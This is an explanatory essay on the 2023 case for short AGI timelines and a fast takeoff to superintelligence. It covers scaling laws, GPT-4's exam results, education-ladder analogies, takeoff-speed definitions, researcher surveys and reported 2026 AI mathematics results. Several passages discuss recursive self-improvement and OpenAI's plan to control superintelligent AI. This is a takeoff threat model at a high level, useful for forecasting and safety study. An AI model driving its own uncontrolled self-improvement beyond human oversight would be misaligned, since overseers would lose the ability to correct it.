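# Short AGI timelines in 2023 and the argument for a fast takeoff to superintelligence

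## What was claimed in 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at roughly all of those tasks. Many researchers had long expected AGI to be decades away. In 2023 some researchers and forecasters began to expect it within a few years, mostly because of the progress of large language models, and above all GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. Many of them expected superintelligence to follow soon after, because the owners of an AGI could use it to develop its successor.

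### Language models and GPT-4

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a document. Developers run it over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right token more likely. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. A user supplies the beginning of a text, such as a question, and the model continues it token by token.

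Scaling means making such models larger and training them on more text with more computing power. It is attractive because prediction improves along a regular curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used. Since b is negative, each tenfold increase in C shrinks the rest of the loss by the same factor. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting the curve to models trained with thousands of times less computing power.

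Loss measures ability only indirectly. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, and its predictions were fairly accurate except on the easiest group. It conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, for example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The breadth of GPT-4's abilities surprised people. A single model wrote working programs, answered medical and legal questions, and explained the joke in a photograph. It scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for exams. According to the same report, GPT-4 also made up facts, could process only a limited amount of text at once, and did not learn from experience.

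Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested GPT-4 and published a long preprint, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence* describes one of their tests. The researchers asked GPT-4 for computer code that would draw a unicorn, and it produced a crude one out of geometric shapes. They then altered the code heavily, deleted the horn, and asked GPT-4 to put it back. The model had to work out which lines of code drew the head, and where on it a horn belongs and at what angle. It succeeded. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems". Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, report the preprint's conclusion that one could fairly call the model an early, still incomplete form of AGI.

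Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, was not persuaded. She told Eisenstein that nobody could reproduce the experiments, since it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI had withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Her objection to the method is fair, because an outsider without access to the training data cannot rule out that it included something close to the test. But it does not change the observation that GPT-4 put the horn back in the right place. Bubeck also reported failures, including a Sudoku puzzle that GPT-4 could not solve.

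### The argument in four steps

From models like these, people who expected superintelligence soon reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Language models are climbing a ladder of human ability. Each generation performs like a more educated person than the last, from school pupil to university student, with the professor some rungs further up.
2. The climb reaches AGI within years, because companies can go on adding computing power and data and improving their methods.
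3. AI research is itself cognitive work, so an AGI can do it. Its owners can set it to build a smarter AI.
4. The smarter AI builds one that is smarter still. Repeating this gives superintelligence within years, or in much less time than that.

The mathematician I. J. Good published a version of the last two steps in 1965, long before language models. In 2023, people had a new reason to think that the starting point was near.

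Each step could be false even if the earlier ones are true. A model might pass every exam that students take and still be unable to carry out a long project. AGI might arrive on schedule but make slow progress on its successor, because experiments need chips and time no matter how clever the experimenter is, or because each improvement is harder to find than the last. So someone can accept the first three steps without accepting the fourth, which is by far the most dramatic.

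### Timelines, and what they are timelines to

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another milestone will arrive, usually given as the year by which it is 50% likely. That year alone doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. In *Shortening Timelines*, a forum post written after the release of ChatGPT, the 50% date moved from the 2040s to the 2030s, which the writer did not find very significant. The change at the early end of the forecast was more worrying. A year before, the writer had been confident that there was essentially no chance of AGI before 2029. That date had since moved to the middle of 2027, and then the writer could no longer rule out AGI before any given date, although the chance of it arriving before 2029 still looked low, at around 3%.

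A forecast also depends on how the forecaster defines AGI. The same post defined it as a system that outperforms average trained humans on 90% of tasks without routinely giving false answers. A reader replied that ChatGPT arguably qualified already, with an SAT score about equal to the average person's. The reader proposed a stricter test, outperforming professionals at most tasks, and gave about a 50% chance that AI would pass it by 2030. People who agree about the technology may therefore still disagree about whether AGI already exists or is years away.

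Baum and Villasenor collected several definitions then in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bubeck's team required only broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above human level. Baum and Villasenor point out that the charter's definition is hard to meet if taken literally. The ten most common jobs in the United States in March 2023 included cashier, janitor, construction worker and bartender, and most of them need a dexterity that robots did not have. Restricting AGI to cognitive tasks removes that obstacle and probably brings its arrival forward by years.

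### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's 2023 statements were more guarded than the four-step argument, though they contained most of its parts. On 24 February, a few weeks before the release of GPT-4, chief executive Sam Altman set out the company's outlook in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and gave no date for it, remarking that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far. He thought progress would likely continue after AGI, possibly at the pace of the past decade and for a long time. He treated an AGI able to speed up its own progress as a special case that could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". Even if the transition began slowly, the company expected it to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". Altman did not say how many months or years he meant by either phrase.

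On 22 May, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They found it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. They described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, which presupposes that the speed is partly a matter of choice.

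On 5 July, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a new team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The team would get a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, and four years to solve the problem. Superintelligence "seems far off now", they wrote, but "we believe it could arrive this decade".

The July sentence says superintelligence could arrive by about 2030, while the May sentence gives 2033 for better-than-expert systems, a lower level of ability. "Conceivable" and "could" are both compatible with a probability of 10%, so the earlier date doesn't show that OpenAI's forecast had shortened by several years in six weeks. Neither document gives a year by which anything is more likely than not, so OpenAI did not publish a timeline in the usual sense. A footnote to the July announcement explains that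 OpenAI was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop, and aimed at superintelligence rather than AGI because it was the harder target. This explanation supports preparing for early superintelligence, which is a weaker claim than expecting it.

Still, the July sentence implies a limit on the length of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If GPT-4 was not yet AGI, the arrival of superintelligence "this decade" leaves about seven years both to reach AGI and to complete the takeoff. The team's plan also relied on the third step of the argument. It meant to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that does research on making AI follow human intent, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The automated researcher would need time to do this work before superintelligence arrived, and a takeoff of a few days would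 leave hardly any.

### What counts as a fast takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known scale of takeoff speeds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lays out Bostrom's stages. Machine intelligence first passes the human level. It later reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself. After that it passes the combined ability of human civilisation. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

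The guide uses Google's search engine to illustrate how weak the feedback is before the crossover. If Google makes search 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time. Its next improvement then comes about 1.0005 times as fast.

Futurists had long contrasted a fast takeoff, meaning a breakthrough inside a small group, with a continuous acceleration spread across many actors. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for continuous acceleration. He reasoned that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world.

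AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes a test for takeoff speed. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows by 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be more extreme than anything in modern economic history. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, both before 3000 BC, and the estimates for the older one are sparse.

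Christiano's test can classify a takeoff differently from Bostrom's scale, because it measures the economy rather than the machines. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. The AI part hardly affects total growth until it is about to overtake the rest. In an invented example, AI drives 0.05% of world output, and that part grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then rises by about 3% in the first year, 7% in the second and 43% in the third, and nearly quadruples in the fourth. It had grown by only about 64% over the four years before that jump, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. If the AI part instead triples each year, total output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and the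 takeoff is slow.

Three imaginary forecasts show how the labels can cross.

| Forecast | Bostrom's scale | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in January 2032, superintelligence in January 2034; world output grows 3% a year through 2033, then doubles during 2034 | Moderate | Fast |
| The same dates for AI; world output doubles from 2030 through 2033, then again during 2034 | Moderate | Slow |
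| AGI in 2070, superintelligence three days later; world output doubles from 2060 through 2063, then again during 2071 | Fast | Slow |

In debates about language models, "fast takeoff" is now commonly used more loosely, to mean a takeoff that lasts a few years or less. All three forecasts in the table would qualify. Someone who predicts a "slow takeoff" by Christiano's test may therefore expect the same events as someone who predicts a "fast takeoff" in this looser sense.

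### Two separate claims

A short timeline means that AGI arrives soon, and a fast takeoff means that superintelligence follows AGI quickly. A person can expect either without the other, for example by predicting AGI in 2028 but superintelligence only in 2060. Altman's February statement treated the two as independent. The copy posted on the Alignment Forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* describes a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. Part of the reason was "compute overhang", computing power that AI developers have not yet put to use. If AGI comes late, a large amount may have built up, and a new system could expand into it all at once.

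*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post from the same year by two outsiders to the company, reconstructs the case more fully. They grant that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. But they claim that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, while there are only a few leading laboratories, all Western, that could agree to slow down together. They add that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it, because researchers can then run safety experiments on very powerful systems.

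Readers raised two good objections. One, replying to the reconstruction, wrote that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can hurry AGI along but can't make the takeoff slow by doing so. Another, commenting on Altman's statement, thought that the release of ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder, the opposite of what Altman described.

The two claims still influence each other. Overhang links late AGI to a fast takeoff. And if weaker systems are already useful enough to speed up AI research, as they are in the kind of slow takeoff Christiano describes, AGI arrives earlier than it otherwise would. Both links pair short timelines with slow takeoffs, whereas the four-step argument pairs a short timeline with a fast takeoff. Evidence that AGI is near therefore cannot substitute for the argument's last step, and given these two links, it counts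 slightly against the most abrupt takeoffs.

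## Exam scores and the ladder from student to professor

The argument for early superintelligence started from the claim that language models are climbing a ladder of human education. People usually describe the upper rungs as graduate-level reasoning, PhD level, professor level and then AGI. The ladder is informal, and people who have written it down disagree about which model was on which rung.

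### Versions of the ladder

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. She expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" next. Asked for a date, she said "a year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. In the same month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler.

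In September 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* placed GPT-4 higher, at college or master's level, and expected PhD-level AI soon. Axios defined PhD-level AI as a system that would generate new ideas and apply expertise across fields.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, AI safety researcher Abram Demski gave the most detailed list of AI models by education level. He ranked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus highest, at graduate-school level "in all the majors at once".

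| Model | Murati | Aschenbrenner | Axios | Demski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | – | – | – | Elementary school |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | – | Preschool | – | Middle school |
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | Toddler | Elementary school | – | High school |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Smart high-school student | Smart high-school student | College or master's | Undergraduate |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | – | – | – | Graduate school |

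GPT-3 is a toddler in one column and a high-school student in another. The columns agree on the order, but that means little, because anyone who gives each new model a higher label than the last will produce the same order. The steps in Demski's list took 8, 16, 33 and 12 months, so they give no steady pace for predicting the date of the next one.

Demski naively extrapolated from the list that AI, improving at a similar pace, would soon surpass the best humans in every field. Benson-Tilsen objected that models learn mostly from what humans have written, so progress might stall within the human range. Demski conceded that this invalidated the argument as it stood, but for other reasons he still expected progress to continue.

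To test the ladder, one needs a measure that doesn't depend on a model's release date.

### GPT-4's exam results

The best evidence for the school and university rungs was the list of exam results that OpenAI published with GPT-4. OpenAI took exam papers from public sources, imitated the real conditions and marking, and estimated where each score would rank among human candidates. The results were uneven, as a selection shows.

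| Exam | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (entry to the legal profession) | about 90th | about 10th |
| GRE Verbal (entry to graduate school) | about 99th | about 63rd |
| GRE Quantitative | about 80th | about 25th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 99th–100th | 31st–33rd |
| AP Calculus BC (high school, for university credit) | 43rd–59th | 0th–7th |
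| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4 earned a 5, the top grade, in nine of the fifteen AP subjects and a 2 in both English subjects. On the AMC 10, a contest for pupils up to the tenth grade, it scored 30 points out of 150. The contest has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points for a right answer, so random guessing earns 30 on average. On the AMC 12, for older pupils, GPT-4 scored 60. It solved 31 of 41 easy programming exercises from the website LeetCode but only 3 of the 45 hard ones.

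No human candidate has a record like this. A law graduate near the top of the class does not usually have to guess at school mathematics. So whether GPT-4 was a high-school student or an undergraduate depended on the exam, and the table of ladders above shows that people chose differently.

Some of the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI ran each exam again without them and reported the lower score. It also found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice questions before its extra training on human ratings. This suggested that its exam ability came mainly from learning to predict text, which made it reasonable to expect further gains from larger models.

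GPT-4's bar exam percentile was too high. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Eric Martínez pointed out in 2023 that the comparison used candidates from February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score well below candidates in general. GPT-4's rank fell when Martínez compared it with a more representative group. The graders also had not used the standard marking scheme. GPT-4 still scored above human pass thresholds.

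*Caveat Lector* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that passing the bar exam once is weak evidence of how a model would handle real legal problems. The exam gives too much weight to knowing the law, the part of a lawyer's work that should be easiest for a system trained on vast amounts of text. But the exam also requires candidates to draft memos on complicated scenarios, and *Caveat Lector* calls GPT-4's performance there "unquestionably impressive".

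### GPQA and the PhD rung

In November 2023 David Rein and colleagues released a harder test, GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions, written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry and meant to be too hard to answer by searching the web. Skilled people from outside the field spent over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after allowing for problems that the experts identified in hindsight.

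Researchers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and guessing gives 25%. So in the year of its bar exam result, GPT-4 was far from PhD level on questions written to require a PhD. Later models did substantially better, but in May 2026 *Sanity Checks* still described the test as useful for telling the leading systems apart.

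A PhD requires a thesis, which takes years and has to contain something new, while each GPQA question has an answer that its writer already knew. Murati was therefore sensible to add "for specific tasks." But GPQA also covers a broader range of knowledge than a PhD does. Someone with a PhD in physics is a non-expert on the chemistry questions, so a model that matches the specialists in all three sciences knows more than almost any one of them.

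### From graduate student to research mathematician

FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, comes closer to research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%, and that it reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the score was 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

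FrontierMath problems still have known answers. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027.

Mathematicians' own comparisons followed the ladder quite closely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, likened it to "a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student", a remark Axios quoted from a *New York Times* podcast. *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, an article from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, compares working with later models to working with "a very, very good graduate student". It still describes the prospect of a machine winning the medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as reassuringly distant.

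In March 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Mathematicians become professors by publishing in such journals, so this bet is a better test than any exam of whether AI has reached the professor level.

### The mathematics of 2026

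Unsolved problems provided harder tests. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that credit for it is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the approach,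 which is a large part of what a professor contributes to a project.

The third result concerns matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. Since the answer has n² entries, ω is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. Nobody had proved that ω is greater than 2.

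OpenAI's AI-generated preprint of 2 October 2026 lowered the upper limit to 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. People soon understood this half of the result. Rafael Pass proved it independently, and a group of three extended the bound to every number system that algebraists call a field. Before the end of the month, Shpilka (2026) explained it for colleagues in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

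On 24 November OpenAI released a proof by contradiction that no method can do better. Suppose some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin. One could then use it repeatedly to compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of compression would make these networks smaller than the minimum size established by a separate theorem, so the algorithm cannot exist.

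In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. OpenAI wrote the proof of the exponent in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) records that on 5 December an outside group rebuilt the proof from scratch and ran it through two separate checking programs without error. OpenAI's papers without such a check have been less reliable, and the company withdrew three in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found.

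Judged by theorems alone, AI has passed the professor rung in mathematics. Generations of professors had worked on matrix multiplication without settling its exponent.

### Whether solving problems is the professor's job

Many mathematicians reject that way of judging. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) accepted that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, they wrote, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the ideas for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work behind them, and the medallists fear that mass-producing solutions this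 way will damage the field.

The declaration is mainly about what AI companies are doing to mathematics, and it does not claim that models are unable to understand a proof. But it is relevant to the ladder from student to professor. Exams work as a proxy for education because a person who passes one has usually acquired the understanding that the exam samples. Similarly, a mathematician who solved a famous problem had usually acquired a broader understanding of the field. If a machine can solve such problems by a different route, a solution no longer guarantees that understanding.

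Timothy Gowers (2026), who also holds a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* but thought it took too narrow a view of mathematicians. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and Gowers thinks the profession has benefited from both. He leads a group at Cambridge that studied how people find proofs in order to teach computers to find them, and he admits that language models now prove interesting theorems without any insights into how people do it.

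Two more replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but observed that universities hire and promote people by counting their papers, a test the machines pass. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they have not fully digested. Nguyen added that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines with enough computing power, that is a discovery about the problems. It also gives reason to doubt the ladder from student to professor, which is based on the assumption that what is hard for people is hard in general.

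The 9/4 paper contains some evidence for the medallists' side. On the way to its main result, the model proved a bound on how large a circuit must be to test whether all the items in a list are different. The bound grows faster than the length of the list, while every earlier bound for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to it. This settled a question open since the 1970s, which a professor would probably have mentioned in the paper's title. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI noticed, and two outside mathematicians had to point it out. Go Check Yourself has since verified the step that connects OpenAI's theorem to ordinary circuits.

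This is a single case, and failing to advertise a result is less serious than failing to find it. But knowing which results matter is part of what separates a professor from a very good student, and no benchmark discussed so far measures that ability.

### What a degree leaves out

A degree level implies abilities that exams don't test, because people who can pass the exams usually have those abilities too. Someone who has passed the bar exam can be assumed to remember what a client said last month, but a model's memory has to be tested. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapted psychologists' tests of ten broad human abilities, including reasoning, perception and memory, and took a well-educated adult as the standard for 100%. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%. Both did well on knowledge. Their worst deficit was in storing long-term memories, which a worker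 must do to learn on the job.

Demski noticed a related gap when discussing category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a model. As long as the questions resembled those in a textbook, Demski could find no flaw in its explanations. When a question had a somewhat new twist, the model made basic mistakes, like a student who had memorised the book and skipped the exercises. The theorems of 2026 show that this was not a lasting limit on AI in mathematics, but they leave open whether the same is true in subjects where no program can check the answer.

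Exams also give the candidate a problem, but choosing problems is one of a professor's main tasks. *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026) reports that only weeks earlier, mathematicians were saying that AI could execute but not decide on a direction. The three results above do not refute that claim, since Erdős posed the first problem and people had long been working on the other two. A research project can also take years, compared with hours for an exam.

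Finally, the distance between rungs has no unit. Nobody can say whether the step from undergraduate to PhD is as large as the step from PhD to professor, so a model's speed on the lower rungs is no firm guide to its speed on the upper ones. Test scores measure progress only slightly better. Todd came to think that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and he attributes some of his forecasts of slow progress to not having seen this earlier. Task length does have a unit, which is one reason later forecasters turned to it.

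In November 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a more careful scheme in *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. It separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many kinds of task it can do). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the thresholds. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, counts as a narrow virtuoso. The general systems of about 2024 reached only "emerging", the level below competent, regardless of their exam results.

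This scheme handles the mathematics of 2026 better than the ladder does. It can rate a system that settles questions no mathematician could settle as superhuman at solving well-posed problems, and rate its other abilities separately. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead. Percentiles also depend on the comparison group, as GPT-4's bar exam result showed. The scheme also depends on good tests, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that existing ones miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

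### Whether the order of the rungs held

In mathematics, the models did climb the ladder. In March 2023, GPT-4 did no better than chance on a contest for fifteen-year-olds. Later models were compared to a mediocre graduate student and then to a very good one. Litt then lost his bet, and models solved famous open problems the same year. The climb took about three and a half years. The people who drew the ladder were right that the models would not stop at the level of a good student, though most of them had no strong argument for this beyond the trend.

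The order from student to professor never held across abilities. GPT-4 performed at a law graduate's level before it could do tenth-grade mathematics, and GPT-5 still had the memory deficit even though its exam knowledge was excellent. Professor-level work in one subject can therefore arrive well before AGI, which requires all the abilities.

The argument for a fast takeoff may not need AGI in that full sense. Demski, following the *AI 2027* scenario, points out that AI only has to keep improving at the abilities used in AI research, and can catch up on the others later. Mathematics is encouraging evidence for this because, like AI research, it rewards long chains of technical reasoning. But testing a new training method takes more chips and time than checking a proof.

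## Surveys, forecasting platforms and individual forecasts

Exam results show what a model can do today but not when AGI will arrive, so several organisations asked people who might know. They asked different groups in 2022 and 2023, and each organisation defined the milestone differently. The dates they collected for a 50% chance of reaching it range from 2025 to 2116.

### The survey of AI researchers

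AI Impacts ran the largest survey in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before the survey. About 15% of those invited took part, which is normal for a survey of this size.

The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. High-level machine intelligence is a higher standard than AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better.

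Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named a year for each. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

In the 2022 survey, the same two dates were 2029 and 2060. The 50% date moved 13 years closer in the 14 months between the two surveys, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during those 14 months.

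The format of the question affected the forecasts more than the year of the survey did. Respondents who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both are shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the format can't explain the whole shift.

### Why tasks and occupations gave different answers

A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines could carry out every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years after 2047. This is odd, since an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job.

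Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys, so it is not an accident of one sample. They mention several possible causes:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted.
- People who answered the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job likely to be among the last to go.
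- Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations.
- Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, against the instructions.

The second explanation seems the most promising, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone with no particular job in mind. The physical-work explanation looks weaker, because computing and mathematics was the most common category among the jobs people named as the last to be automated.

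The field has not settled on the 2047 estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a finding relevant to takeoff: the median respondent gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. These figures are hard to reconcile with even odds that machines will beat people at everything by 2047.

### What the researchers expected after human-level AI

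About 300 respondents read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Other respondents estimated how soon such changes would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were almost the same in all three surveys.

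| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

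The typical researcher thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong, yet gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years. That is low, given that the two years start when machines already beat people at every task. Someone who gives 10% for two years and 60% for thirty mostly expects the takeoff to last decades, though the survey did not ask about five or ten years.

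The table also shows that GPT-4 changed researchers' opinions about when human-level AI would arrive, but not about what would happen next. People who grew more worried about a fast takeoff in 2023 could not cite those opinions as evidence that a takeoff would be fast.

Answers to another question count mildly against the argument. Respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if one of its inputs had been halved. They thought halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced progress the least, and halving the fall in the price of computing the most. If they are right, large numbers of automated researchers would help less than the argument assumes. But unusually many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

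### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a running estimate. It had two questions about AGI, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass. For "weak" AGI, the system must pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the SAT's mathematics section, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play. For full AGI, it must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, answer exam questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car.

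80,000 Hours criticises the full version as too strict because it includes the model car, and an AI could do most office work without being able to handle parts. It also considers the full version too lenient, because a system could pass without being able to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea.

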